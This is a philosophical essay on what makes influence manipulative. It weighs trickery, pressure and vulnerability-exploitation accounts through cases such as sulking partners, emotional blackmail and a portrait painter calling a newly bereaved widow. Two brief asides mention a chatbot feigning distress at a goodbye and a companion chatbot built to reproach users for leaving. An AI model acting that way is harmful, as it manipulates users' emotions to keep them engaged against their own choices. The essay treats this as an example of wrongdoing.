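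Mike could also manipulate Janice with her guilt about the embezzlement. He might make the guilt too strong by persuading her that she had ruined the family forever. Or he might bring up the theft whenever she wanted to spend Christmas somewhere else, even years after she had repaid the money. Her guilt might still fit what she once did, but it would have no bearing on where she should spend Christmas.

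### Whose standard of fit?

For the holiday case to count as manipulation in her draft, Barnhill has to suppose that Mike himself thinks Janice's guilt is excessive. Many fathers would think their daughter ought to feel that guilty. Noggle considers three standards, an objective one, the target's own, and the influencer's, and chooses the influencer's. On his view, what matters is whether Mike is trying to lead Janice away from what Mike takes to be the right response.

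He gives two reasons. One is a parallel with lying. A person who sincerely says something false is mistaken but hasn't lied. The other is that people can follow a rule against manipulation only if they can tell when they are breaking it. They may not know which emotion is really fitting, or what the other person thinks is fitting, but they can know what they themselves think.

This choice has an uncomfortable consequence, which Noggle accepts. A racist who frightens his neighbours about a minority does not manipulate them if he sincerely believes they ought to be afraid. Noggle adds that the sincere racist may be worse than a cynic who stirs up the same fear without believing in it, because he holds the pernicious beliefs, but his vice is racism rather than manipulation. The tearful father who believes his daughter has betrayed him would not count as a manipulator either.

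Jason Hanna instead defends an objective standard, on which sincerity makes no difference to whether the fear is faulty. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) gives strong examples against Noggle's choice. Egon is an egotist who believes that the ideal state for other people is whichever one suits him. He flatters, deceives and plays on their emotions, but he never leads anyone away from what he considers ideal for them, so by Noggle's definition he never manipulates anyone. This seems backwards, because self-absorption ought to make a person more likely to be a manipulator. And if Egon, in a moment of sympathy, treated someone honestly and so led her away from what he considers her ideal state, his kindness would count as manipulation under the same definition.

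The alternatives have problems too. Werner points out that on a purely objective standard, one person could manipulate another by encouraging an attitude that both had carefully considered and sincerely thought right. Noggle doubts that an objective standard exists for every emotion, since reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. The target's own standard looks worst in cases like Janice's. It implies that if she already believed she deserved to feel guilty about everything, nobody could manipulate her by making her feel guilty.

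Werner reports that Noggle later proposed judging an individual's guilt by the influencer's standard but using an objective standard for public policy, such as rules on whether doctors may nudge their patients. An objective standard also helps with messages that have many authors. Dozens of people may work on a single campaign advertisement, and under the influencer's standard it is unclear whose opinion of the voters' fear would count.

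Werner objects that this splits the concept in two without explaining how the halves are related. The objection doesn't seem decisive, because we already distinguish whether a statement is false from whether the speaker lied. If the alarm salesman sincerely believes that burglars are everywhere, that affects how we should judge him, but the new mother's fear is still unfitting and she has still bought an alarm she doesn't need.

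The salesman might also never have wondered whether burglary is common. Barnhill describes an extreme narcissist, Maria, who has no opinion about what other people ought to feel. Dunstan would extend the trickery account to cover "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. The salesman could then count as a manipulator even though he has no standard of his own to violate.

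### Disagreement, charm and threats

If manipulation depends on whether feelings fit the facts, people who disagree about fit will disagree about manipulation. Barnhill regards this as a point in the account's favour. One critic called Lars von Trier's film *Antichrist* "cheaply manipulative", whereas she finds his films sad and disturbing but not manipulative. She also argued with her friends about Barack Obama's "Yes We Can" speeches, some of which she thought were hollow and raised more hope than their content warranted. Most of her friends thought the hope was appropriate, and a few agreed that it was unwarranted but saw nothing wrong with that.

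One would expect these disagreements if judgments of manipulation follow judgments of whether an emotion fits the facts. The last group is harder to place. Perhaps they thought hope was useful or pleasant whether or not the facts supported it, but approving of hope for those reasons is different from saying that it fitted. The account won't settle arguments about films and speeches, but one can tell a holiday from an injury without a complete theory of fitting emotion.

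A more serious objection is that some manipulation may produce no faulty state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples include charm and emotional blackmail. Another of Barnhill's comparisons provides the best reply about charm. Asking someone on a date in a cute, flirtatious way needn't be manipulative, but the nurse's flirting is. Finding someone charming is a good reason to go on a date with her but has very little to do with whether to take heart medicine. If Irving charms Tonya until pleasing him matters more to her than the merits of her plan, her desires have become faulty in the way Noggle describes.

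Emotional blackmail is harder to explain away. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he has made or he will hurt himself. If Mark is bluffing, her fear rests on a false belief, much as a user's sympathy would if a chatbot feigned distress at a goodbye. But if he means it, her fear is warranted, and eating a bad lunch to keep him safe is sensible. A trickery theorist might reply that Mark, like Hansel, is getting her to give his wishes too much weight. This reply seems to fail, because Carola is responding to the danger he is in and may not care about his wishes at all. On Noggle's later theory, manipulation is an attempt to get someone to make some kind of mistake, but a defender of that theory would still have to say what Carola's mistake was.

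### Klenk on fitting anger and the manipulator's aim

Klenk also argues that someone can manipulate people through an emotion that the facts warrant. For example, a politician makes sexist remarks because he expects his opponents to respond angrily and their anger to put off undecided voters. The opponents do get angry, as they should, and he benefits.

A trickery theorist can reply that the opponents are instead mistaken about his intentions. Klenk anticipates this reply and thinks the norm they violate would have to be something like "do not act on disingenuous influences", which would make manipulation a matter of getting someone to break a rule against being manipulated. But the theorist can avoid this circularity, because opponents who take a calculated remark for an unguarded one simply have a false belief. If they know that he is baiting them and decide that silence would be worse,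 it is much less clear that he has manipulated them.

Klenk also objects that manipulators don't usually aim to make people reason or feel wrongly. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level wants pupils to eat salad, and doesn't care whether they choose it for a bad reason. Similarly, Mike wants Janice to stay at home, but doesn't also want her guilt to be excessive.

But people intend their means as well as their ends. If Mike knows that Janice would still go on holiday if she felt only as much guilt as the trip warrants, he sets out to make her feel more. This reply works only for manipulators who consider whether the feeling is warranted. Someone who uses whatever works, without considering this, doesn't intend the feeling to be unwarranted. Klenk concludes that manipulation is a form of negligence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether his method helps the other person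 see her reasons. Dunstan instead extends the trickery account to bullshit, so that it covers some of the same manipulators.

### Grief at a chosen moment

An emotion can fit its object and still distort a decision about something else. In another of Noggle's examples, Jill is anxious because her employer may soon lay people off. She and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit over the holidays, and Jack reminds her of the lay-offs because he can bully her more easily when she is anxious. Her anxiety is warranted and he has said nothing false. Noggle still counts this as manipulation, because Jack has made the lay-offs prominent in a decision they have nothing to do with.

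Noggle (2018) states the principle more generally in *Manipulation, salience, and nudges*. Drawing attention to a true fact is manipulative if it makes the fact more salient than its relevance to the decision warrants, but merely highlighting a true and important fact is not.

Grief can distort a decision in this way. Suppose Irving wants to borrow money from Tonya, and before asking he gets her talking about her mother's last weeks. Her grief has no bearing on whether he will pay her back, but it takes up the attention she needs to judge that. On Noggle's account, Irving has manipulated her, even though her grief fits her loss and she believes nothing false.

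In the original story, however, Irving never mentioned Tonya's mother. He waited until the evening, when Tonya was already at her loneliest, and then asked for the loan. Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt to move someone away from the ideal, and it isn't obvious that Irving moved her at all. In the case of the loan, a trickery theorist could reasonably answer that Irving chose when she would decide to make sure her attention was elsewhere.

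It is less convincing if Irving is asking her to turn down a job abroad and stay near him. Tonya's loneliness is then relevant, because it tells her something about what living abroad would be like. She may see how much she would miss him more clearly in the evening than in the morning, when she is busy at work. If so, her grief is warranted and she is paying attention to the right things, and a trickery theorist has to conclude that Irving didn't manipulate her. Anyone who still thinks he took advantage of her must look for the fault outside her state of mind.

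## Pressure that falls short of coercion

If Mark means it when he threatens to hurt himself unless Carola eats his terrible lunch, he hasn't tricked her. She eats because his threat has made refusing worse for her. On the pressure account of manipulation, such pressure is enough to manipulate someone, provided it falls short of coercion.

The pressure account is most useful for nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which are hard to explain as trickery. But few philosophers offer it as a complete theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most who discuss manipulative pressure think people can also manipulate in other ways.

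### From request to compulsion

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg placed the ways of getting people to act along a "spectrum of force". It runs from compulsion proper through compulsive pressure, coercion proper, coercive pressure, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests. Guards who carry a protester out of a building, for example, are using compulsion proper. Feinberg thought the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act fell somewhere around manipulation and persuasion.

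In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a case from the middle of this range that they call manipulation. A patient needs a drug. His doctor could convince him with reasons or coerce him, but instead she makes it clear that she will be upset if he refuses. The patient still doubts that the drug is his best course, but he takes it because he feels intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with her. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward.

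The doctor's displeasure gives the patient a reason to take the drug, but not a medical one. He learns from it only what his next appointment will be like. If she had said she was worried about what would happen to him without the drug, he would have learned something about his illness.

Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer no longer mainly wants to convince the other person in good faith, but wants to "procure or engineer" her agreement by putting pressure on what he takes to be "manipulable features" of her motivation. A doctor does this when he stops explaining and starts to look hurt to get a patient to agree.

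Kligman and Culver also distinguish manipulation from coercion, which they say involves incentives so strong that "it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person not to so act". We can expect a rational patient to put up with a cross doctor, so the doctor in the example only manipulates him. If she threatened to stop treating him and he could not reach another doctor, she would be coercing him.

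This criterion has trouble when little is at stake. Suppose two drugs are equally good and the patient has no preference, but his doctor will be slightly annoyed if he picks the second. No rational person would annoy her for nothing, but she has hardly coerced him into picking the first. The criterion also has to exclude attractive offers. Cohen imagines a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man who offers you a million dollars for them. You might find the million dollars harder to resist than the threat, yet we would normally call only the threat coercive.

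Cohen concludes that the amount of pressure doesn't reliably distinguish manipulation from coercion. Even if it did, philosophers would still disagree about where to draw the line. Some put it where the pressure becomes irresistible, others where responsibility for the act shifts to the influencer. A teenager might find a friend's taunts irresistible and still bear most of the blame for what he does next.

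### Emotional blackmail

Irving's threat to sulk or stop being Tonya's friend is emotional blackmail. He threatens to withdraw his company and goodwill, which matter to her only because she is attached to him.

He also controls whether she suffers this consequence. If he truthfully warned her that her sister would never forgive her, he would be reporting something he could not prevent, and she might be grateful to know. But when he says that he himself will never forgive her, the outcome is at least partly up to him. Similarly, a developer who has a companion chatbot reproach users for saying goodbye chooses to make leaving unpleasant.

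But people can't always help how they feel. Suppose Tonya plans to marry the man who ruined Irving's business. Irving may be unable to stay close to her, and it would be fair to tell her so before the wedding. He would drift away even if telling her didn't change her decision. An emotional blackmailer, by contrast, threatens to withdraw because he expects the threat to change her mind.

Irving probably doesn't owe Tonya his friendship, but he could still wrong her by threatening to end it. His right to leave doesn't give him the right to use the threat of leaving to control a choice that is hers to make. Similarly, a blackmailer may be free to tell an embarrassing true story about someone, and free to ask that person for money, but it doesn't follow that he may demand money for his silence.

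Whether a threat to withdraw is justified depends largely on how it relates to the choice it is meant to influence. A woman who tells her husband that she will leave unless he stops drinking is deciding what she is willing to live with. If she threatened to leave unless he voted for her candidate, she would be using the marriage to get something unrelated to it. The form of withdrawal also matters. If Irving and Tonya share a flat, he may owe her ordinary politeness even if he doesn't owe her friendship, in which case weeks of rudeness would be harder to justify than moving out.

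The same words can therefore express different kinds of influence. Cohen's example is "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" Depending on the couple, this could be a reminder of the consequences of refusing, manipulative pressure or intimidation. He thinks it depends on how the two people judge each other's seriousness, vulnerability and commitment.

Claudia Mills might not call Irving's threat manipulation at all. She prefers to reserve the word for some ways of changing a person's inner state rather than her external situation. Irving has changed Tonya's situation, because she can no longer both carry out her plan and keep his friendship. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that emotional blackmail interferes with Tonya's psychology at least as directly as Iago interferes with Othello's by leaving the handkerchief for him to misinterpret. Mills's distinction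 seems to separate the two cases without a good reason.

### Saying that it would hurt, and sulking

Suppose Ruth has a place on a three-month course abroad, and her partner Daniel doesn't want her to go. He could tell her, truthfully, that he would be lonely and hurt. Or he could insist that nothing is wrong, then sigh and answer in single words until she gives up her place.

Daniel's unhappiness gives Ruth a reason to stay whether he tells her about it or sulks. If he tells her, she learns how her leaving would affect him even if he kept quiet, and she can ask how bad it would be or suggest that he visit. If he sulks, he also makes things unpleasant for her until she gives in. Honesty is not a complete defence, however. If he tells her every night for a fortnight how lonely he will be, he is nagging her, because she already knows.

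In *Sulking into Sex*, Patwardhan (2024) describes in detail how sulking works. The sulker withdraws but stays near enough for the other person to notice, and he makes normal contact depend on her support for what he wants. He is more angry than sad, and he usually blames her. Because he says so little, she has no explicit accusation to answer. He may not realise that he is sulking.

Patwardhan writes mainly about people who sulk when a partner refuses sex, drawing on first-hand accounts, nearly all from women. Patwardhan argues that even an unsuccessful sulk often wrongs the partner, because the sulker blames her for something that isn't wrong. She may come to feel guilty or lose trust in him, and she usually has to repair things between them. Patwardhan extends the argument to sulking about things other than sex, so it would apply to Daniel too, since Ruth does nothing wrong by taking the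 course.

A trickery theorist can explain part of this, because undeserved blame often produces undeserved guilt. But Ruth might feel no guilt and give in because she can't stand another silent dinner.

Patwardhan also argues that successful sulking for sex is often coercive and undermines consent. Sarah Conly, Alan Wertheimer and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan have all denied that such pressures undermine consent. Patwardhan's case is more plausible when we consider that a sulk typically lasts a long time, affects everything the couple does together, and happens again the next time the woman refuses. We can reasonably expect someone to sit through one gloomy evening, but perhaps not through months of silence from the person she lives with. By Kligman and Culver's criterion, the same behaviour could begin as manipulation and become coercion.

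### What trickery and pressure have in common

Ruth can see what Daniel is doing when he sulks, whereas a lie works only if she doesn't see through it. Yet we call both manipulation, which is puzzling. One response is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, roughly as Rudinow defined it as either deception or playing on a weakness. This definition covers both kinds of case but doesn't explain why both count as manipulation.

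Patricia Greenspan, in *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003), suggests that manipulation typically combines elements of coercion and deception. Cases of it "seem to have a foot in both" without fitting squarely into either. In one of her examples, a psychology class conditioned its behaviourist professor to move out of his favourite corner of the room. The students withdrew their approving looks when he stayed there, which put a kind of pressure on him, and he didn't know that they had planned this. Greenspan doesn't think they exactly deceived him, but the concealment made the pressure more effective, because their boredom would have bothered him much less if he had known it was staged.

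Emotional influence often involves the same combination. A friend who says that everyone will despise you if you leave the party early is threatening you with disapproval and probably exaggerating it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Greenspan as holding that all manipulation involves both deception and pressure, and objects that some cases involve only one. Teenagers can press a friend to smoke without giving him any false belief, and a person can misdirect someone without pressuring her. These cases refute that theory, but Greenspan probably doesn't hold it. She says she isn't trying to spell out the conditions of manipulation, and she gives examples in which nobody hides anything. At some faculty meetings, for instance, everyone is expected to announce their vote before the secret ballot, which makes it harder to dissent. She thinks objectionable cases of manipulation all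 set unfair terms of social exchange.

### Noggle's Mistake Account

Noggle thinks trickery and pressure both get people to make mistakes. He first proposed this in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) and developed it into what he calls the Mistake Account in his 2025 book, *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status*. Trickery produces a mistaken state of mind, whereas pressure produces a mistaken choice by getting the target to act against her better judgment. Philosophers call such choices akratic, as when a man has another drink while thinking that, all things considered, he shouldn't.

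Suppose Ruth values the course at 10 and avoiding a week of Daniel's sulking at 3. If she gives up the course to end the sulk, she loses 10 to gain 3. If she knows this and gives in anyway, because the silence is unbearable tonight and the course is months away, she has acted akratically. Noggle thinks manipulative pressure succeeds only in this way, when "the target mistakenly chooses the lesser good".

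If the sulking would make Ruth worse off by 12, giving in becomes her least bad option, and she makes no mistake in choosing it. As Cohen explains the theory, the sulking is then no longer manipulative pressure. Daniel also doesn't exert manipulative pressure if he offers Ruth something that makes staying at home her best option.

The theory describes some kinds of pressure well. For example, a parent who has resolved not to buy any more sweets gives in after ten minutes of a child's nagging at the checkout, and soon regrets it. Michael Cholbi similarly suggests that a manipulator can wear down people's resistance to temptation until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values.

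The patient who takes the drug to please his doctor is harder to classify. If he thinks refusing would be best but can't bring himself to disappoint her, he acts akratically. But if he thinks, correctly, that her goodwill over the next ten years will matter more than his doubts about one prescription, he makes no mistake, even though she has pressed him in the same way.

### Giving in for the sake of peace

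People often give in to pressure for sensible reasons. Patwardhan quotes a woman who says she has often let her husband have sex with her because he sulks and she is too tired, and afterwards "I get some peace". She may be right that refusing would make her evening worse. If so, she hasn't acted against her better judgment, but her husband has still put wrongful pressure on her.

Noggle could reply, among other things, that a person who gives in misjudges the long-term harm, because the sulker learns that sulking works. Patwardhan's observation that sulking tends to become a habit supports this. But Ruth might take the habit into account and still decide that she needs a quiet night because she has an exam in the morning.

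Alternatively, he could say that Daniel coerces Ruth whenever giving in is her least bad option. That may be true of months of silence, and Patwardhan would probably agree, but it is much less plausible if Daniel sulks about which film to watch. Ruth barely cares about the film, so even a mild sulk can make it rational to let him choose, but nobody would say he coerced her.

A third reply is that manipulation requires only an attempt to cause a mistake, so Daniel could be manipulating Ruth even if her choice turned out to be reasonable. But Klenk's point about manipulators' aims applies here too, since Daniel wants only to win, not to cause a mistake.

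Cohen makes the same kind of objection using an example from Barnhill. One parent wants a family camping trip and the other doesn't. While they are discussing it, the first parent calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the reluctant parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them. Cohen calls this a clear case of manipulative pressure in which the target sees exactly what is happening and makes no mistake.

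Noggle could answer that the first parent manipulated the situation, not the other parent's mind. But sulking also changes the situation, by making refusal more unpleasant. If he excluded all such cases, his theory would no longer cover emotional blackmail, which it is supposed to explain.

In another of Cohen's examples, you can't make up your mind even though one option is plainly best by your own standards. A friend, knowing that you will end up choosing it, pesters you until you shout that you'll take it. Cohen thinks your friend has manipulated you without leading you into a mistake. This example is less persuasive, since one might call the friend merely impatient.

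More generally, he argues that living with other people requires some willingness to give way, even when it doesn't seem strictly rational. Others sometimes notice things we have missed but can't explain them at the time. Ruth might reasonably take Daniel's displeasure as a sign that she has overlooked something, and give his wishes a little extra weight. Someone who sulks to get their way takes advantage of this willingness.

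Cohen seems to be right that pressure can be manipulative without causing a mistake. Even when Ruth gives in for good reasons, Daniel is at fault for making it hard for her to refuse when the decision was hers. The Mistake Account still explains why pressure so often leads people to do things they regret.

### Why the same sulk moves some people and not others

If Daniel sulked at a colleague, she could have lunch with someone else. Patwardhan notes that people rarely sulk at strangers, partly because strangers are unlikely to do anything about it. Even between partners, the same sulking can have different effects. If Ruth has her own income and a sister nearby, she can spend the evening with her sister and take the course. But three days of silence may be more than she can bear if she has recently moved to the country, has no money of her own and talks to nobody but Daniel.

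According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pressure account similarly suggests that people who are financially, socially or emotionally desperate are especially vulnerable to threats to make their situation worse. We therefore can't tell how much pressure a sulk exerts without knowing who it is aimed at. A sulker who knows that his partner has nobody else also knows that even a slight sulk can be enough to pressure them.

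Greenspan remarks that the implicit threat in manipulation can come from the target's own psychology, so the manipulator may not have to do anything to create it. Suppose Irving tells Tonya, soon after her mother's death, that he would like her to turn down a job abroad, and adds sincerely that he won't be angry if she takes it. He has attached no penalty to refusing his request. But he is almost the only person she has left, and she turns the job down because she dreads disappointing him.

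## Exploiting a vulnerability without deceit or pressure

Soon after Tonya's mother died, Irving asked Tonya to turn down a job abroad, and she did because he asked. He had told her the truth and promised not to be angry, so if he wronged her, it was apparently by taking advantage of the state she was in. On the vulnerability account, that can be enough. To test this claim, we need to know what counts as a vulnerability and as taking advantage of one, and we need a case in which nothing else is wrong.

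### Kinds of vulnerability

In *Vulnerability*, Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013) distinguish two ways theorists use the word. Some mean a condition everyone shares, since we all have bodies that fail and people we can lose. Others mean that some people are more exposed than most, usually because they are less able to protect their own interests. Robert Goodin, who takes the second view, adds that people are vulnerable to particular agents and in particular respects. Tonya has hardly anyone besides Irving, so she is vulnerable to his disappointment in a way that a woman with a dozen close friends would not be.

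Mackenzie and colleagues think both uses are right, and they sort vulnerabilities by source. Inherent vulnerabilities, such as hunger, illness and the need for company, come with being human, though age and health affect how severe they are. Situational ones come from circumstances. A flood makes anyone who loses a home vulnerable, but an insured family in a rich country may recover quickly while a family in a poor country suffers for years. Pathogenic vulnerabilities are an especially troubling situational kind that arise from abuse or injustice, or from help that backfires. For example, a woman with a cognitive disability needs carers, and that need exposes her to sexual abuse by them.

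A vulnerability can also be potential or actual. Every fertile woman could suffer dangerous complications in childbirth, but whether a particular pregnant woman is in danger depends on her health and the care she can get. Similarly, anyone who loves someone could lose them and grieve, but only some people are grieving now.

Sometimes an influencer creates the vulnerability he later uses. If Irving had spent a year quarrelling with Tonya's friends until they stopped visiting, he would have made her dependent on him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgment) and "negging" (making her feel bad about herself) may leave a person easier to manipulate the next time. But someone who does these things is at fault before he asks for anything, so a better test of the vulnerability account is a case in which he had no part in causing the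 vulnerability.

### Taking advantage

Goodin and Allen Wood both connect exploitation with vulnerability, but they disagree about why it is wrong. For Goodin, exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them. The opportunity is greatest when one person controls something that another depends on and can't get elsewhere. Goodin thinks people with this kind of power have a special duty to protect those subject to it.

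Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, says that to exploit a person is to use her or her capacities by taking advantage of a vulnerability. Exploitation isn't wrong by definition. We object to it because we think it is shameful to exploit someone and degrading to be exploited. As Mackenzie and colleagues explain his view, vulnerability is openness to being used rather than harmed. An exploiter could therefore charge his victim a fair price and even leave her better off.

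In *Exploitation*, Wertheimer (2020) also treats exploitation as taking unfair advantage and tries to separate it from manipulation and oppression. Benjamin Ferguson likewise argues in his doctoral thesis that a theory of exploitation should begin with the ordinary idea of "taking unfair advantage".

Wertheimer is right to distinguish exploitation from manipulation. Suppose a tow-truck driver finds a motorist stranded in a snowstorm and charges her ten times the usual fee. He exploits her need, but it would be odd to say that he manipulates her, because she understands her situation and makes a sensible decision. Exploitation presumably counts as manipulation only if it takes advantage of something about how the person decides.

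### Playing on a weakness

Rudinow's 1978 definition allows for manipulation without deception. In the final version, which Barnhill reports, one person attempts to manipulate another if and only if he attempts the "complex motivation" of her behaviour, either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of hers. Complex motivation means getting someone to act in a way that you expect to change her goals. If you tell a man on his way to the station about a shorter route, you are only helping him towards a goal he already has. But when Jones wants to play poker, his wife tries to make him want to stay at home instead by playing on his sexual desire.

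The word "supposed" matters because the definition is about attempts. A flatterer who wrongly thinks his colleague is vain has still attempted to manipulate her.

Barnhill restates her own definition in similar terms, because she thinks they are closer to what people ordinarily mean. On this version, manipulating someone means making her succumb to a weakness. Bush's insecure need to seem tough is a weakness in Barnhill's sense, but his hope of re-election isn't, since acting on it usually serves his interests. So she thinks Cheney manipulates him and Rove doesn't. The smell of cookies likewise plays on a weakness in house buyers but not in a bakery's customers.

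A trait that helps someone in one setting can be a weakness in another. In another of Barnhill's invented scenes, Bush went to Yale and feels a competitive malice towards anyone who went to Princeton. Rove spurs him on by reminding him that his likely opponent is a Princeton man. If the malice is cold and controlled, it helps Bush campaign, and Barnhill sees no manipulation. She then supposes that Rove is secretly working for the opponent and knows that voters will see the malice in a debate and turn against Bush. The malice is now a "contextual weakness", and Rove manipulates Bush by arousing it.

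Grief can also create contextual weaknesses. For a week or two, a widow's wish to honour her husband may leave her unable to say no to anyone who mentions him, even though the wish itself is not a defect.

### The widow and the portrait

Suppose Martin paints memorial portraits from photographs and charges $600, the usual price for similar work. He reads in the newspaper that Helen's husband has died. He knows from experience that widows find it hardest to refuse him on the evening after the funeral, when the relatives have gone home, so he visits her then. He shows her honest samples, tells her the price and says he will understand if she isn't interested. He doesn't try to stir up her grief. Helen had never thought of buying a portrait, and a month later she would have declined, but that evening she orders one.

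The argument for the vulnerability account runs as follows:

1. Martin tells Helen nothing false, gives her no unfitting feeling and attaches no penalty to refusing.
2. He wrongs her.
3. If deceit, unfitting feelings and pressure don't explain the wrong, what remains to explain it is the use he makes of her condition.

So exploiting a vulnerability can wrong someone without deceit or pressure. Martin would also be manipulating Helen under Rudinow's definition, because he gets her to want something new by playing on a weakness.

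### Are Martin's methods clean?

Someone who holds the hidden-influence account will say that Martin hid his reason for coming that evening, and Martin would probably fail Dowding and Oprea's disclosure test too. But suppose he tells Helen on the doorstep that he always comes after the funeral because people find it harder to say no then. Most widows would turn him away, but Helen is too worn out to refuse, so she orders a portrait. Martin has concealed nothing in this case, but his conduct hardly seems better.

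A trickery theorist has more grounds for calling Martin's conduct manipulative. Martin doesn't revive Helen's grief as Jack revives Jill's anxiety about the lay-offs, but he does make sure she decides while distracted. And if Helen orders the portrait while thinking she ought to keep the money, she acts against her better judgment, which is a mistake on Noggle's later theory.

To avoid this, suppose instead that Helen thinks it over and decides that a portrait is worth $600 to her. Her husband is constantly on her mind, as one would expect, and he is relevant to whether she should buy a picture of him. In a month she will care more about other things and value the portrait less, but that doesn't mean she is mistaken now.

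There may also be some pressure, since it is awkward to turn away a man sitting in your living room with his samples on the table. Martin could avoid this by putting a leaflet through the door for Helen to find when she gets home.

The changes that make the first premise safer make the second more doubtful. Martin clearly wrongs a widow who can't think straight if he sits in her living room. But if she reads a leaflet, thinks clearly and decides that she would like a portrait, many people would accuse him of bad taste at most. The vulnerability account needs a case between these two.

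Suppose Martin telephones Helen one evening because he expects her to be grieving and too tired to weigh a decision with her usual care. He tells her what he is selling, what it costs and why he has called that evening, and she could hang up without awkwardness. She believes nothing false, and her grief fits her loss. But she is as tired as he expected, and she says yes without weighing the decision as carefully as she normally would.

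A trickery theorist could call Helen's tiredness a faulty state of mind, but Martin didn't cause it. To condemn him, Noggle would have to count using a faulty state as manipulation, as well as producing one. That would be a reasonable change, but it would bring his account much closer to the vulnerability account.

### Can a fair bargain wrong her?

Someone might deny that Martin wrongs Helen even in the telephone version. She gets a portrait worth what she pays. If he had never called, he would have done nothing wrong and she would have had no portrait. Offering her a fair bargain seems no worse than ignoring her.

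Undertakers seem to support this objection, since they too sell to widows in the worst week of their lives. But an undertaker has to deal with Helen that week because the funeral can't wait until she feels better, and an honest one would be just as happy to serve her if she were calm. Martin doesn't have to sell her the portrait that week, and he would be sorry to find her calm because he would expect to lose the sale.

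Martin could also have called Helen a month later, so ignoring her isn't his only alternative. He doesn't owe her a call then either, but people can have duties about how they do optional things. For example, someone who chooses to invite the neighbours to dinner shouldn't serve them spoiled fish.

Martin probably wronged Helen, but not very seriously. If she later thought about why he had called when he did, it would be natural for her to feel that he owed her an apology, and perhaps the chance to cancel. This is some evidence that he wronged her, though people sometimes expect apologies that nobody owes them. One could instead say that he behaved shabbily without wronging her in particular, since a person can be greedy or callous without giving anyone grounds for complaint.

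### What else could explain the wrong?

If Martin did wrong Helen, intrusion on her grief is the most obvious explanation other than exploitation, but it can't explain why his call seems worse than a random call from a polling company would have. If a pollster had called that same evening to ask about her internet service, the call would have been just as long and just as unwelcome.

Martin may have failed in a duty to protect Helen, since Goodin thinks that anyone in a position to assist has some duty to protect the vulnerable. But that failure doesn't explain the wrong, because a neighbour who could have comforted Helen that evening and didn't bother has also failed to protect her, without doing what Martin did. Harm doesn't explain the wrong either, if the portrait really was worth $600 to her.

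This leaves Martin's use of her condition, so the third premise looks fairly secure, although it doesn't explain why using someone's condition wrongs her. Goodin would say that such use is unfair, and Wood that it is degrading.

### Price, timing, motive and hindsight

Suppose Martin charges Helen $1,800 because he knows that she won't compare prices that week. Goodin and Wertheimer could say that he takes unfair advantage of her. *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* argues that the deepest wrong in exploitation is extracting excessive benefits from people who can't reasonably refuse, and that a duty not to take advantage of vulnerabilities doesn't fully explain this wrong. On this view, the higher price could make the sale wrongful if Helen was in no state to refuse, but at $600 Martin's benefit doesn't look excessive.

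But $600 is a fair price for someone who wants a portrait, and Helen didn't want one until Martin called. The price can divide the gains from the sale fairly even if Martin shouldn't have sought the sale that evening. This favours Wood's view, on which Martin could degrade Helen by using her even if he charged her nothing and only wanted a picture for his shop window.

If Martin calls a month later and uses the same words, Helen has no complaint. She also can't accuse him of exploiting her if he calls on the evening after the funeral without knowing that anyone has died, even if she says yes for the same reasons. He begins to exploit her if he learns during the call that she has just buried her husband and presses on because this improves his chances. If Helen calls him that evening, she has chosen the time herself. He would still be kind to suggest that she sleep on it, and on Goodin's view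 he may have a duty to do so.

Motive matters too, but it need not be greed. If Martin calls that evening because he believes a portrait comforts people most in the first few days, and would gladly call later if that suited Helen better, he isn't exploiting her, even if he is wrong about that. If he picks that evening because she will find it hard to refuse, he is exploiting her, even if he then gives the money to a hospice. He could largely undo this by offering her a full refund at any time in the next two months, though a seller who relied on her weakness would be reluctant to make that offer.

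Finally, suppose Helen comes to love the portrait. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) discusses an example from David Enoch in which a kidnapper keeps a woman in a cellar with little but a piano, and she develops a passion for playing it. She can be glad she learned to play without approving of the kidnapping. In the same way, Helen can love the portrait and still resent how Martin got the order.

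Sometimes even approval of the treatment itself shows little. Klenk also discusses Martha Nussbaum's example of Vasanti, who after years in an abusive marriage came to see abuse as a normal part of a woman's life. Helen's approval would count for more, because Martin's call didn't shape her standards. If she recovered and said she was glad he had caught her when he did, since otherwise she would have put it off for ever, she might mean that he hadn't wronged her, or she might just be forgiving him.

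### Bakers, teachers and therapists

Using someone's susceptibility is not enough to make a person an exploiter, since many decent people do it. A baker relies on customers' appetite, a teacher relies on her pupils' wish for approval, and a therapist earns her living from people who are often in a worse state than Helen. Greenspan observes that we often endorse an element of manipulation between people who are close, as when someone cheers up a friend.

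But not every susceptibility is a vulnerability, because some don't work against the person who has them. An ordinary passer-by who smells fresh cookies and buys one is getting what he wants. But if the baker learns that a neighbour who is struggling with binge eating walks home at six o'clock, and the baker starts putting out a fresh tray at five to six, he is doing something very like what Martin did.

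The teacher and the therapist often deal with real vulnerabilities, but they can say that they use them to benefit the person who has them. A trickery theorist would agree that this is not manipulation, since Noggle counts therapy that brings a patient's desires into line with her own judgment as counselling.

The vulnerability account adds something when the vulnerable person no longer benefits. Suppose a therapist's patient has recovered but keeps coming because he is lonely. She never tells him that he needs more treatment, and she is pleasant company. If she lets this go on for years because she likes the income, she seems to be exploiting him. Mackenzie and colleagues hold that responses to vulnerability should aim to restore people's autonomy as far as possible. A therapist who shares that aim will want her patient to stop needing her, even though she will lose a client.

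### Does "weakness" depend on the trickery account?

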